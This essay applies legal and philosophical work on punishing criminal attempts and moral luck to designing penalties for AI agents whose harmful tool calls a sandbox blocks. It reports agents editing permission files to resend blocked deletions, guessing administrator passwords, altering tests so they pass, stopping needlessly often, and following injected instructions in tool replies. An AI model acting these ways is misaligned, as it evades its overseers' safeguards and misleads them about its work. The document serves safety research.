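Economists usually assume that people commit a crime if the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, uses this model to explain why the law punishes failed attempts. Punishing them makes punishment more likely, and it costs less than catching more of the people who succeed, because the police who chase successful thieves already come across unsuccessful ones.

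Suppose 70% of pockets hold $100 and the rest are empty. A pickpocket can't tell which are which, so each try is worth $70 on average. The police catch half of all pickpockets, and this one owns $150, which is the most a court can take. (To keep the example simple, nobody recovers the stolen money.)

| What the court punishes | Expected fine per try | Expected gain per try | Fine needed to deter |
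|---|---|---|---|
| Only successful thefts | $52.50 | $70 | Over $200 |
| Empty pockets too | $75 | $70 | Over $140 |

The pickpocket steals under the first rule but not under the second. Raising the fine for successful thefts would in principle deter the theft equally well, but this pickpocket couldn't pay it.

Punishing attempts on empty pockets deters the pickpocket only because he can't tell which pockets are empty. If he could, he would pick only full ones, each offering a certain gain of $100 against an expected fine of $75, and punishing attempts on empty ones would have no effect. Deterrence depends on the chance of success as the offender sees it, which is the *subjective probability* in the title of Friedman (1991), *Impossibility, Subjective Probability, and Punishment for Attempts*.

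A sandbox that blocks every harmful action is like a street where every pocket is empty. A court that fined only completed thefts would never fine a pickpocket there, however large the fine. Similarly, a penalty that depends on harmful consequences never applies to an agent whose harmful actions are all blocked.

Tort law, under which victims sue for compensation, normally ignores attempts. Shavell argues that it doesn't need to penalize them because people who cause accidents seldom avoid being sued, so making them pay for the harm is enough incentive. Similarly, a consequence penalty works without an attempt penalty in a throwaway copy of the file system.

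### Charging for the risk

Shavell also compares harm-based liability, under which people pay for the damage they cause, with act-based liability, under which they pay the expected damage whether or not any occurs. If an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, an act-based rule charges $100 every time. Both rules give the same incentive on average. Many safety and environmental regulations are act-based.

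In the disk-space example, an act-based rule would subtract *p* (the probability of destroying the backup multiplied by the harm penalty of 1) for every deletion the agent makes without checking, including deletions of worthless folders. With the block in place, trying first then earns

0.98 − 0.12*p* − *p*

on average, which exceeds the safe route's 0.88 only when *p* is below about 0.09. That is the threshold that results from penalizing each blocked attempt by 1. After a proper check, the agent knows what the folder holds and can delete a worthless one without a charge.

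Act-based liability also works for people with little money. In Shavell's example, a person needs $100 to pay the act-based charge but $1,000 to pay for the harm. An agent is in a similar position if its reward can't fall below zero. Suppose a harmful deletion goes through in a throwaway copy and the run scores zero. Trying first then earns 0.98 × (1 − *p*) on average, which beats the safe route whenever *p* is below 0.10, no matter how valuable the backup was. If losing the backup should count as a harm of 10, that amount can't be deducted in full. But deleting a folder with a 2% chance of holding the backup would incur an act-based charge of only 0.2, which lowers the reward for deleting it to 0.78, enough to make the agent check.

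Penalizing risk also prevents GRPO's division by the standard deviation from shifting the threshold to 0.5. Under an act-based penalty of *p*, deleting a worthless folder gets a reward of 0.98 − *p*. If *p* is above 0.10, this is less than the safe route's 0.88. The safe route then gets the higher reward in every group, whether or not the folder holds a backup, so the division doesn't affect which route training favors.

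According to Shavell, the main disadvantage of act-based rules is that the authority has to know the probability of harm. Designers who generate their own tasks can know this more easily than a court, because they decide how often a folder with a given description holds a backup. For tasks copied from real computers, they would have to estimate that frequency.

### Whether an attempt should cost as much as the harm

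According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, some American states follow the common law and treat an attempt as less serious than the completed crime, while others punish the two equally, with exceptions for certain crimes. The Model Penal Code also punishes them equally, except that it treats an attempt at a crime of the highest grade as one grade lower.

In the economic model, whether an attempt should be punished as severely as a completed harm depends on what the court knows. Shavell concludes that a court with full information about the act can work out the potential harm and impose the same penalty as for causing it. His later book describes a victim who drinks poison but dies of an unrelated heart attack before it takes effect. The court learns nothing about the poison's strength from the heart attack, so deterrence theory gives no reason to punish the poisoner less. But if the victim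 drinks the poison and survives, the dose may have been too low, and the failure is some evidence that the act was less dangerous.

A block is usually more like the heart attack, because it stops the deletion for reasons unrelated to how much damage the deletion would have done. But the detector makes errors, so a blocked call may have been harmless. Suppose 5% of the calls it checks are harmful. With the error rates of the full pipeline in Anthropic's product, about 92% of the blocked calls would be harmful, so the expected harm of a blocked call is 0.92 times that of a confirmed harmful call. With the fast first stage alone, 37% would be harmful. A designer who relies on a crude detector therefore has a good reason to penalize blocked calls less than confirmed damage, and the gap should shrink as the detector improves.

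### Keeping a reason to stop partway

A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence cannot be punished more for killing the victim. If the law makes penalties rise with the harm, people who have started on a crime still have a reason to choose the less harmful version. Economists call this *marginal deterrence*.

The same thing can happen within a run. Suppose the sandbox in the disk-space example blocks a deletion, but the agent could use two more calls to edit the file that lists its permissions and send the deletion again. If this works, the run takes three calls and earns 0.94 before penalties. Giving up and taking the safe route earns 0.86. If the second attempt also fails and the agent then takes the safe route, the run takes nine calls and earns 0.82.

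If the grader penalizes each run only once, however many harmful calls the agent makes, the agent has already incurred the penalty when its first call is blocked. Trying to get around the block then raises its expected reward if the attempt has more than a one-in-three chance of working. A second penalty of just over 0.08 would remove this incentive, even for an agent certain to succeed.

Rules that withhold the whole reward after one violation cannot penalize further violations. Under Sha and colleagues' rule, an agent that makes a single tool call on a malicious request loses the whole reward, and four more calls add no penalty. A designer can end the run at the first such call, as Anthropic does in some evaluations, but then does not learn what the agent would have done next.

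Shavell points out that marginal deterrence can conflict with deterrence in general. To leave room for heavier penalties later, the law may have to punish lesser crimes so lightly that it encourages them. The same conflict arises for an agent whose reward can't fall below zero. A penalty of 0.88 for the first blocked deletion uses up the entire reward. A penalty of 0.40 leaves the agent with 0.46 to lose, but the agent then gains by trying first as long as the risk is below about 0.19, instead of 0.10.

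A related argument, from the eighteenth-century Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria, is that attempts should carry a lighter penalty so that people who have begun a crime have a reason to give it up. Shavell replies that the law can punish interrupted attempts in full as long as it is lenient toward abandoned ones. He also answers the worry that an offender who misses and faces the full sentence anyway may as well try again. If the first attempt carries five years whether or not it succeeds, and doing harm on a second attempt carries ten, the offender still has something to lose. Both replies assume that a court can tell abandoned attempts from interrupted ones and count repetitions, which courts may find difficult but which can be done in a sandbox by reading the log.

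### Deterrence and training

Criminal law mostly works by deterring people who have never been punished. They know the penalty exists, weigh it against what they would gain, and decide against the crime. Shavell notes that if deterrence were perfect, the state would never have to punish anyone for wrongdoing.

A penalty in training, by contrast, changes the agent only through runs that receive it. Suppose an agent tries a harmful deletion in 1% of its runs, and GRPO compares sixteen runs at a time. About 85% of the groups contain no such attempt, so the penalty has no effect on them, however large it is. If training eliminates the attempts, the penalties stop too, and the agent may forget its caution, as the Pong agents did.

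The closest legal counterpart to a training penalty is *individual deterrence*, the effect of a punishment on the person who receives it. Shavell considers it of secondary importance. Drivers who know that speeding carries a 30% chance of a $100 ticket have no reason to slow down after getting one, since the odds haven't changed. Those who had only guessed at 30% may raise their estimate to 40% or 50%. Shavell cites studies that found imprisonment has little effect on whether people offend again. A policy-gradient update directly makes the penalized call less likely. It doesn't need to change the agent's estimate of anything, so training can work even where individual deterrence is weak.

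The contrast is less sharp for language models because they can read. A designer can state the rule and the penalty in the instructions, and the model may obey without ever having been penalized. This resembles ordinary deterrence, or perhaps ordinary obedience. But the model's response depends on its earlier training, and a model that repeatedly got more reward by ignoring such notices would learn to ignore them.

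The law excuses people whom the threat of punishment can't influence, such as the insane, and deterrence gives no reason to punish them. A training update changes an agent's behavior whether or not the agent understands it, so this excuse doesn't apply to training.

The law also excuses people who could not reasonably have known the rule, because a threat can't deter someone who has never heard of it. Training, however, can teach an unannounced rule by penalizing violations until they stop. The excuse is still worth keeping in training because the agent will learn to avoid the wrong things if the sandbox's hidden restrictions differ from those where it will work.

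*Entrapment* is a defense for people whom an official induced to commit a crime they would not ordinarily have committed. Shavell gives the example of a game warden who persuades a hunter to shoot at bald eagles. If the hunter would never have done it otherwise, there was nothing to deter, and the warden's effort was wasted. In training, some temptation is necessary, because the penalty has no effect until the agent makes the mistake. A designer who wants to penalize a one-in-a-thousand error has to build tasks that make it common. But if a task provokes behavior that would never occur in real work, Shavell's reasoning implies that correcting it gains nothing. The agent may also become timid or learn to recognize traps.

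### Intent without a confession

All three systems require intent, or something close to it, for an attempt. Lord Bridge said intent is what turns an otherwise innocent act into a crime. A sandbox records every call but can't record what the agent believed, and agents' own statements about their beliefs have proved unreliable.

In Shavell's economic account, intent matters mainly as evidence rather than for its own sake. People who mean to do harm are more likely to succeed, tend to do more damage, are harder to deter because they want the result, and take more care to avoid getting caught. Shavell imagines a hunter who shoots a companion while a deer runs between them. If the only witness was far away, the court needs to know whether the hunter had a motive. With a close-up video of the shot, it could judge how dangerous the act was without asking about intent. A full log of tool calls is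 similar to that video because it shows which folder the agent named, which options it used and whether it looked inside the folder first.

The law of attempts fits the disk-space example poorly because the agent is trying to free space and ignores the risk of destroying a backup. A person who did this in England would probably not be guilty of attempting to destroy the backup, because the 1981 Act requires intent. The act-based safety regulations that Shavell describes are a closer parallel, since they penalize people for creating a danger, whatever they intended. The law of attempts fits better when the user asks for something malicious, such as emailing out every cloud credential, and the agent makes the tool calls to do it.

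The case changes if the agent has read that the folder holds the only backup. The agent might still want only to free disk space, and the House of Lords considered a similar defense for the buyer of the video recorder. She mainly wanted a cheap machine, and her belief that it was stolen was incidental. Lord Bridge rejected this defense. If the recorder had really been stolen and she had known it, her main aim would not have been a defense to the completed crime, so it could not be a defense to the attempt. By the same reasoning, wanting only the disk space does not excuse an agent that knowingly deletes a backup.

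A grader can check what the agent had been shown, though not whether it knew. New Jersey's version of the Model Penal Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, offers a suitable standard. The original Code judges people by the circumstances as they believed them to be, while New Jersey's version judges them by what a reasonable person would have believed. A grader applying that standard would use the log to decide what a careful agent would have concluded from the text it had received before the call. If a file listing had already labeled the folder as the only backup, the deletion gets the full penalty, even if the agent wrote that the folder was probably empty. If nothing in the run pointed to a backup and no available check would have revealed one, the deletion was an accident.

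## Moral luck and punishment by outcome

Hal and Peter drive away from a bar drunk and lose control of their cars on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter 2.5 to 15 years in prison, according to *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008). The two men made the same choice, and neither controlled whether anyone was by the roadside. Legal systems differ on how much the result should add to the sentence, and philosophers ask whether it should count at all.

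A consequence penalty punishes agents by outcome, as Massachusetts law does with Hal and Peter. If two agents each delete a folder without checking it, and only one folder held a backup, only the agent that deleted the backup loses reward.

### What a person controls

The problem is known as *moral luck*, the title that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel both gave to papers for a 1976 symposium. Nagel's *Moral Luck* starts from a principle most people find obvious, that it is wrong to judge people morally for what they could not control. Yet whether a reckless driver kills anyone depends on where the pedestrians are, and a murder attempt can fail because a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Moral luck occurs when an important part of what someone did depended on factors outside their control and we judge them for it anyway.

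Kant denied that luck could matter in this way. He held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and Nagel assumes he would have said the same about a bad one. On this view, Hal and Peter are equally to blame. Adam Smith accepted the principle too, but admitted that in particular cases people's feelings depend on the actual consequences.

Nagel doubts that these feelings are just a passing reaction. Someone who has left a baby alone in a running bath knows, before finding out what happened, that they have done something terrible if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence or attempt, blame seems to match the person's fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, this formula assigns no blame to an attempt that does no harm, just as a consequence penalty doesn't penalize a blocked call.

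Nagel doesn't think we can drop the principle of control, because it seems right each time we apply it to a new case. But applying it consistently leaves nothing to judge, since luck also affects people's temperament, the situations they face and the earlier causes of their choices. He concludes that the problem has, in a sense, no solution.

Luck in circumstances matters for training as well as luck in outcomes. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. People in other countries might have behaved just as badly in his situation. An attempt penalty removes luck in outcomes but not luck in circumstances, since a model that never meets a tempting folder in training never receives the penalty. A designer can put the model in the situation it missed and see what it does, which nobody can do for a person who never lived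 in Nazi Germany.

Williams's paper, which The Information Philosopher reproduces in a later version, is about how people look back on their own decisions. His main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with strong claims on him to paint. Nobody can know beforehand whether he has the talent, and Williams argues that only success can justify the choice. The reason for a failure also matters. If an injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from painting, he never learns whether he was right to go. If he paints and turns out to have no talent, the project itself was a mistake. A block resembles the injury because it stops the deletion without showing whether deleting the folder was a mistake.

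Williams also describes a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls *agent-regret*, which a passenger would not, and we would have doubts about a driver who got over it too easily. Nagel objects that such feelings need not be moral ones. The painter's success may determine how he feels about leaving, but that does not mean it justifies his choice to the people he left. Williams says in a footnote that how the law should punish is a different matter, so his paper gives little guidance on penalties.

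### Punishment as a lottery

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, David Lewis (1989) describes Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and effort. Dee hits and faces execution, while Dum misses and faces a short prison sentence. Lewis considers the usual justifications for this difference and finds them all inadequate. Deterrence can't explain it, because "attempters make no separate choice about whether to succeed". Success is some evidence that the offender tried harder, but it is unreliable, and a court usually has better evidence. A sandbox log, for example, is better evidence of how hard an agent tried, because it records whether the agent tried again after a refusal.

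Lewis then offers his own justification. He imagines a system in which everyone who attempts murder, successfully or not, must draw a straw and is put to death if it is short. An offender who exposed the victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Offenders who impose the same risk therefore receive the same punishment, an equal risk of death.

Lewis changes this procedure step by step. The draw could take place before the trial. Those who draw a long straw could serve a short prison sentence, so that people take the trial seriously. An exact reenactment of the crime could replace the straws, with the offender losing if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, the original crime could serve as its own reenactment, so that the offender dies if the victim did, which is the practice Lewis set out to explain. On this account, Dee and Dum receive the same punishment,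 a short sentence plus a lottery, which Dee loses.

Lewis is not sure that this makes the practice just. We often accept equal chances as equal treatment, for example when we draw lots for a burden that people cannot share. But it is hard to call two punishments equal when one offender dies and the other goes free. Lewis suspects that the lottery is unjust and admits that he can't explain why.

This objection doesn't arise in training. Dee and Dum are different people, and only one of them dies, whereas the eight runs in a GRPO group all contribute to one update of the same policy, so a penalty doesn't harm one run and spare another. A designer can leave open whether a language model could ever deserve punishment, and ask only what behavior a penalty produces. A penalty for an honest mistake can therefore be useful even if nobody would say the agent deserved it, and a penalty's fairness is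 no reason to use it if it teaches the wrong habit.

### What the lottery teaches

Suppose that an unchecked deletion does harm with probability 0.1, and that the sandbox draws the folder's contents separately for each run. A penalty of 1 for harm then costs the agent the same on average as a fixed charge of 0.1 for every unchecked deletion, which is the act-based rule that Shavell describes. The fixed charge has no variance, whereas the penalty for harm has a variance of

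0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09

and therefore a standard deviation of 0.3. If eight runs all delete the folder, the chance that none of them is penalized is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. In those cases the rewards give no sign that deleting is risky. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 0.01 would take 900 deletions. With the fixed charge, one is enough.

With some algorithms, more runs are enough to average out this noise, but standard GRPO has a further problem. If all eight runs delete the folder, a fixed penalty gives no learning signal, because every run gets the same reward. The lottery doesn't help either. If one of the eight runs does harm and the runs are otherwise alike, that run gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These advantages add up to zero, and the update favors whatever incidental wording distinguished the lucky runs from the unlucky one.

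For comparison, the algorithm needs some runs that didn't delete the folder. Suppose four runs delete it and four take the safe route, and each deletion has a 0.2 risk of causing harm. Deleting is the worse choice, with an expected reward of 0.78 against 0.88 for the safe route. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 for deleting, the four deleting runs always get an advantage of −1. With a penalty of 1 for harm, their advantages depend on which deletions happen to cause harm.

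| Deletions that do harm, out of four | Probability | Average advantage of the deleting runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 41% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.49 |
| 3 | 3% | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0.2% | −1.00 |

Weighted by probability, the average is about +0.22, so training favors deletion even though it earns less. Dividing by the standard deviation again causes this, because it shrinks a large penalty and magnifies the short route's small advantage. Without the division, the average would be negative, as it should be. The lottery and the fixed charge can train opposite habits even when the average penalty is the same.

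Blocking harmful calls also makes the average penalties differ. Lewis requires that the lottery be settled late enough that offenders can't know the result before they decide whether to commit the crime. A sandbox that blocks every harmful call settles it in advance, since the agent always escapes the penalty for executed harm, and the agent can learn this by trying. Only the fixed penalty then has any effect.

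A designer can restore the lottery by borrowing Lewis's idea of a reenactment. After blocking a deletion, the sandbox runs the same command in a throwaway copy, and the grader penalizes the agent if the backup disappears. Lewis points out that a reenactment spares the court from having to measure the risk. To set a fixed charge instead, the designer has to measure it, and must first decide what counts as the risk. Lewis lists four possibilities:

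- the objective chance of harm
- what a well-equipped observer would reasonably expect
- what someone with the offender's information would reasonably expect
- what the offender actually expected

In the disk-space example, the folder either holds the backup or doesn't. An observer who could look inside would put the risk at 0 or 1, and basing the penalty on that would make it a lottery again. The agent's actual expectation is hard to use because agents' statements about their beliefs are unreliable. That leaves a reasonable expectation given what the agent had seen, which corresponds to *p*. The designer could estimate *p* by generating 100 folders that would look the same to the agent and deleting each one in a throwaway copy. If 12 deletions destroy a backup, the penalty is 0.12.

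### How people weigh outcomes

The philosophers rely on what people find natural to say about cases like Hal and Peter, and psychologists have measured this. Cushman had participants read eight short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. A separate group of 160 people answered each kind of question. The table shows how much of the variation in the answers each factor explained.

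| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People mostly judged the attempt when asked whether an act was wrong, but they also gave weight to the result when asked about punishment. *Mental states*, a review by Kupfer et al. (2026), likewise reports that the importance of intentions and outcomes varies with the type of judgment. This could matter to a developer who trains a grader on human ratings. If people judge agents as they judge humans, asking raters how wrong a blocked call was would produce something close to an attempt penalty, while asking how much the agent should be punished would produce more lenient scores.

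In another experiment, Jenny's partner let go of the metal in time but then picked up a different hot piece and was burned anyway. In these stories, people blamed someone who had tried to do harm less than they did when nobody got hurt. Cushman explains this by proposing that people judge in two separate ways. They start from the harm and look for its cause, and they also start from the act and examine the person's state of mind. If they find that something else caused the harm, they clear the person who tried to cause it. A human rater might make the same mistake with an agent whose deletion was blocked shortly before a disk failure destroyed the same files.

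An act's outcome can greatly change how much punishment people think it deserves. After a teenage driver unknowingly ran over two children hiding in a pile of leaves, Cushman asked people online about the case. According to Nautilus' *How the Tension Between Mercy and Blame Shaped Our Legal Codes*, 94% said the driver deserved prison. When the story had no children in the leaves, 85% said there should be no punishment.

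Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, question whether people would still judge the lucky and the unlucky differently after reflection. In the welding study, each participant saw only one version of a given story, so nobody had to compare a lucky Jenny with an unlucky one.

### The trembling hand

*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) tested the effect with real money. One player divided $10 between themselves and another player by rolling one of three dice. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, split it evenly on one, and gave it all to the other player on one. A second die usually split the money evenly, and a third usually gave it all away. The choice of die showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results.

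The other player, the responder, could then raise or lower the first player's earnings by up to $9, at no cost. The experimenters carried out this decision in only one game in ten, so that choosing a fair die would look generous rather than strategic. Responders committed in advance to a decision for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Thirty pairs played this version, and another 60 played two comparison versions.

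A selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Of the 30 responders, 11 reacted only to the result, none only to the choice, and 14 to both. The other five gave $9 every time.

Some of this may reflect a wish to even out the money. In one comparison version, the first player had to roll a single die with equal odds of each result, and a selfish result still lowered the response by $2.17. People punished bad luck more when the player could influence the odds, which accounted for the other $2.12 or so.

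### Whether punishing accidents teaches

Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing an accident can teach a lesson, but only to someone with some control over what happens next time. They add that judging by results protects against people who lie about their intentions. Neither reason applied in their anonymous, one-off game, so they suppose the players were following habits from ordinary life.

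A grant report on the website Grantome gives the example of a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. The child meant no harm, but a mild scolding might encourage more care. Scolding a child who dropped the plate during a seizure would achieve nothing. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, develops this idea into a general theory that people punish accidents because punishment exists to change behavior.

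*Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) tested the role of control with several stories. In one, a doctor can give a treatment with a 66% chance of a full recovery or one with a 33% chance, and could publish a prestigious paper if the patient doesn't recover. The doctor chooses the better treatment, and it fails. In another version, the patient is allergic to the worse treatment, so the doctor has no choice. Across the stories, participants punished characters who had chosen freely slightly more than those who had no choice (2.93 against 2.43 on a nine-point scale), even though the characters with a choice had passed up a selfish option. In a follow-up experiment, participants saw the characters who had chosen freely as more of a cause of the bad result.

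This fits the theory that punishment follows control, but the lesson would be wrong, since the doctor had already made the best choice. Penalties based on consequences can be wrong in the same way in a single run, when an agent that checks a folder carefully but misses something scores worse than one that deletes blindly and gets lucky. Averaging over enough runs corrects this.

The experiments show that people punish accidents, but they do not show that the people punished learn more as a result. The grant proposal included a plan to use dice and darts to compare how people learn from punishment based on outcomes and from punishment based on intent. The project report describes how people punish and choose partners, but gives no result for this comparison.

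Even if punishing accidents works well for children, there is less reason to do it with an agent in a sandbox. A parent notices the broken plate but not the dozen times the child carried plates carelessly without breaking one, so punishing the accident makes up for the carelessness that went unnoticed. A sandbox records every call, so the grader can penalize each unchecked deletion without waiting for one to do harm. The worry about lying also matters less if the grader looks at the calls and ignores the agent's explanations.

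Outcomes can still reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent might copy log files to another disk and fill it, causing the nightly backup to fail. This is a good reason to let accidents happen in a throwaway copy of the system and penalize them there, but it doesn't justify excusing a recognizably dangerous call because a block stopped it.

People use different evidence when choosing whom to deal with in future. *To Punish or to Leave*, which adapts the dice game, predicts that people will choose partners by intent alone, because intentions predict future behavior better than accidental results do. The grant report confirms that people who paid to punish accidents ignored those accidents when choosing partners. A developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to release a model. Suppose a model makes five unchecked deletions during a test, each with a 10% risk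 of destroying a backup. There is a 59% chance that none of them does any harm, so a test that counted only damage would pass the model more often than not, while the log would show all five deletions.

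## Setting the penalties and testing without the block

A designer who penalizes both attempts and harm still has to choose the size of each penalty, and some reasonable-looking choices give an agent a better score for destroying the backup than for being blocked. The table compares five runs of the disk-space example, all with a folder that holds the backup. In the second run, the agent asks the user about the folder before taking the safe route. The harm penalty is 1, and the attempt penalty is 0.5 for each harmful call, blocked or not.

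| Run | Calls | Harm penalty only | Attempt penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 6 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Asks, then safe route | 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One blocked attempt, then safe route | 7 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Three blocked attempts, then safe route | 9 | 0.82 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
| Deletes the backup | 1 | −0.02 | 0.48 | −0.52 |

With only the harm penalty, asking and trying earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to ask. With only the attempt penalty, the agent earns more by destroying the backup than by making one blocked attempt, because destroying it finishes the task in a single call. If the block misses some deletions, training reinforces whatever wording got past it.

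Using both penalties fixes this, but three blocked attempts still score worse than destroying the backup. Within a run, the agent always loses more from harm than from another blocked call. But the algorithm also compares runs. If one run deletes the backup at once and another gives up after three blocked attempts, the update favors the run that deleted the backup.

If the block stops every deletion, the last row cannot occur, and the last two columns train the agent identically. The combination matters only if the block can fail or the sandbox sometimes lets a deletion through.

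### Caps and repeated attempts

The designer can cap the total attempt penalty for a run. An agent that makes *n* blocked attempts and then takes the safe route earns 0.88 − 0.02*n* minus the total penalty. This is more than the −0.52 earned by destroying the backup if the total penalty is below 1.40 − 0.02*n*. A cap of 1.2 therefore ensures that an agent that takes the safe route after fewer than ten blocked attempts earns more than one that destroys the backup.

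Within that cap, the designer can deduct 0.5 for the first attempt and 0.7 for the second. The second penalty is larger because the agent has read a refusal by then, whereas the first attempt may be an honest mistake or a false alarm. The run with three blocked attempts then scores −0.38. The third attempt lowers the score by only the 0.02 deducted for the call, so there is little to deter it. Ending the run at the third refusal would solve this, as would a larger harm penalty. With a harm penalty of 2, destroying the backup scores −1.52, which leaves room to deduct 1.0 for the third attempt.

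A cap also limits the total penalty an agent can receive from false alarms on a long, harmless task. The arithmetic supports caps, but the training experiments below that use them don't compare them with uncapped penalties.

Penalty sizes matter only if the learning algorithm preserves them. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports this problem in training models that read images and text. Its method preserves the safety penalty's weight and corrects bias in the safety grader's scores. Together, these changes cut harmful answers on new tests from 8.9% to 4.8%.

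*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot models, normalizes the task reward and the safety cost separately before combining them. It raises the weight on safety whenever the average cost exceeds a limit, so the designer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of a penalty. For a tool-using agent, the same method could raise the penalty in response to false alarms from the detector, unless the designer first corrects the detector's error rate.

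### Combined penalties in trained agents

A reward for a tool-using language model that combines most of these elements comes from Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. A checker examines each command before it runs. Supported commands run for real in a container or a service that the program can reset, and the checker then inspects what changed. The reward is

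*R* = 0.60*S* + 0.20*E* − 0.20*P* − 0.05*U* + 0.10*H* − 0.75*B* − 0.05*F*ᵤ − 0.12*F*ᵣ

*S* stands for task success and *E* for gathering enough evidence. *P* measures how far the agent exceeded the authority the task needed, and *B* measures the severity of blocked actions. *U* penalizes long runs and repeated loops, and *H* rewards correctly handing a task to a human. The last two terms penalize malformed actions and forbidden reads.

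Success with full evidence earns 0.80, so a blocked action with a severity of 1 would cancel nearly all of it. *P* depends mainly on the worst excess in the run, and the part that penalizes individual steps is capped, so repeating the same excess adds little to *P*.

Tu and Tu trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 tasks with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%, and the share in which the agent exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The model completed 99% of the runs, so it had not become idle.

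These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, that run scored 98% and the other two 86%. Tu and Tu chose the weights by hand and did not test alternatives, so the result shows that a combined reward can work but not which terms were responsible.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) tested more directly whether training should target forbidden calls or only successful harm. The agent, Qwen3-8B, did banking, travel and office tasks in which tool replies contained planted instructions meant to hijack it. A program called a gate, built from a written policy, marked the calls it would have blocked. Yu then trained the agent on pairs of runs, making the good run in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely. Every condition used the same good runs but drew its bad runs from a different pool.

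| Source of the bad runs | Bad runs with a forbidden call | Runs with a forbidden call after training | Successful attacks after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without a forbidden call | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% |
| Any failure | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% |
| Runs where the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% |
| Runs with a forbidden call | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

Before training, 37.2% of runs contained a forbidden call and 12.4% of attacks succeeded. Labeling successful attacks stopped attacks about as well as labeling forbidden calls did, but it left twice as many runs with forbidden calls. An evaluation that counted only successful attacks would not have shown this difference.

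The comparison has limits. The policy did not forbid everything the attackers wanted, so only 34 of the 63 runs labeled as successful attacks contained a forbidden call. Yu also used the same gate to choose the bad runs and to measure the result. Ending the bad runs right after the forbidden call helped too. When Yu cut them at a random point instead, the share of runs with a forbidden call rose from 9.2% to 16.9% in a single training run. Because the method uses pairs and not a numerical reward, it does not show how large a penalty should be.

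In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested a penalty on a simulated robot that steers around obstacles, with and without a filter that corrected unsafe movements. One part of the penalty grew with the size of the breach, and another part was capped. Each trained agent then attempted 1,000 new courses.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
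| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only the filter did worse when tested without it than the agent trained with neither the filter nor the penalty, much like the shielded agents in Snake. Adding the penalty to the filter prevented nearly all of this loss in performance. The agent trained with only the penalty did almost as well as the one trained with both, but it had to collide with things during training to learn.

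### Credit for stopping and reporting

Sometimes an agent should stop without finishing. Suppose the sandbox blocks it from deleting the backup, and it then tells the user what happened and leaves the task undone. With both penalties, it scores −0.04 for two calls and −0.5 for the attempt, a total of −0.54. This is slightly lower than the score for destroying the backup.

A credit of 0.5 for reporting would raise the score to −0.04. But if the agent can also get the credit by reporting before it tries anything, it earns 0.48 without doing any work. The safe route then earns more than reporting immediately only if the agent has at least a 60% chance of completing it, whereas a 10% chance is enough without the credit. The designer can avoid rewarding agents for giving up early by offering the credit only on tasks with no legitimate solution, which is easy to arrange when the designer writes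 the tasks.

Giving agents a way to report a problem seems to help even without training. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which something blocked every legitimate repair. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or altered the test files to make the tests pass. Gemini 3.5 Flash did something unsafe in 18.0% of these runs, and the next three models in 3–4%. All the unsafe requests came after the agent had seen enough evidence to know it was stuck. When the agents had a tool for reporting that they were stuck, only 29 runs contained an unsafe request, 24 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

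Permission to stop can also make an agent stop too often. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis, where a failed earlier step sometimes means the agent should not continue. Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as completing the task raised its rate of correct stops from 23% to 79% but lowered its rate of correctly continuing from 82% to 67%. The instruction had less effect on most models, and 12 of the 13 tested still stopped correctly less than half the time.

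An agent that never reports during training also never earns the credit for reporting. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found this problem in models that solve reasoning tasks. Its reward gives 0 for admitting defeat and −1 for a wrong answer, but the models admitted defeat too rarely to learn from it. The method therefore adds a refusal to the end of each failed attempt and puts this version in the training batch with a reward of 0. A designer could do the same with reports after a block, though the model would be learning from text it didn't write. Telling the model about a reporting tool during training might produce enough real reports to avoid this.

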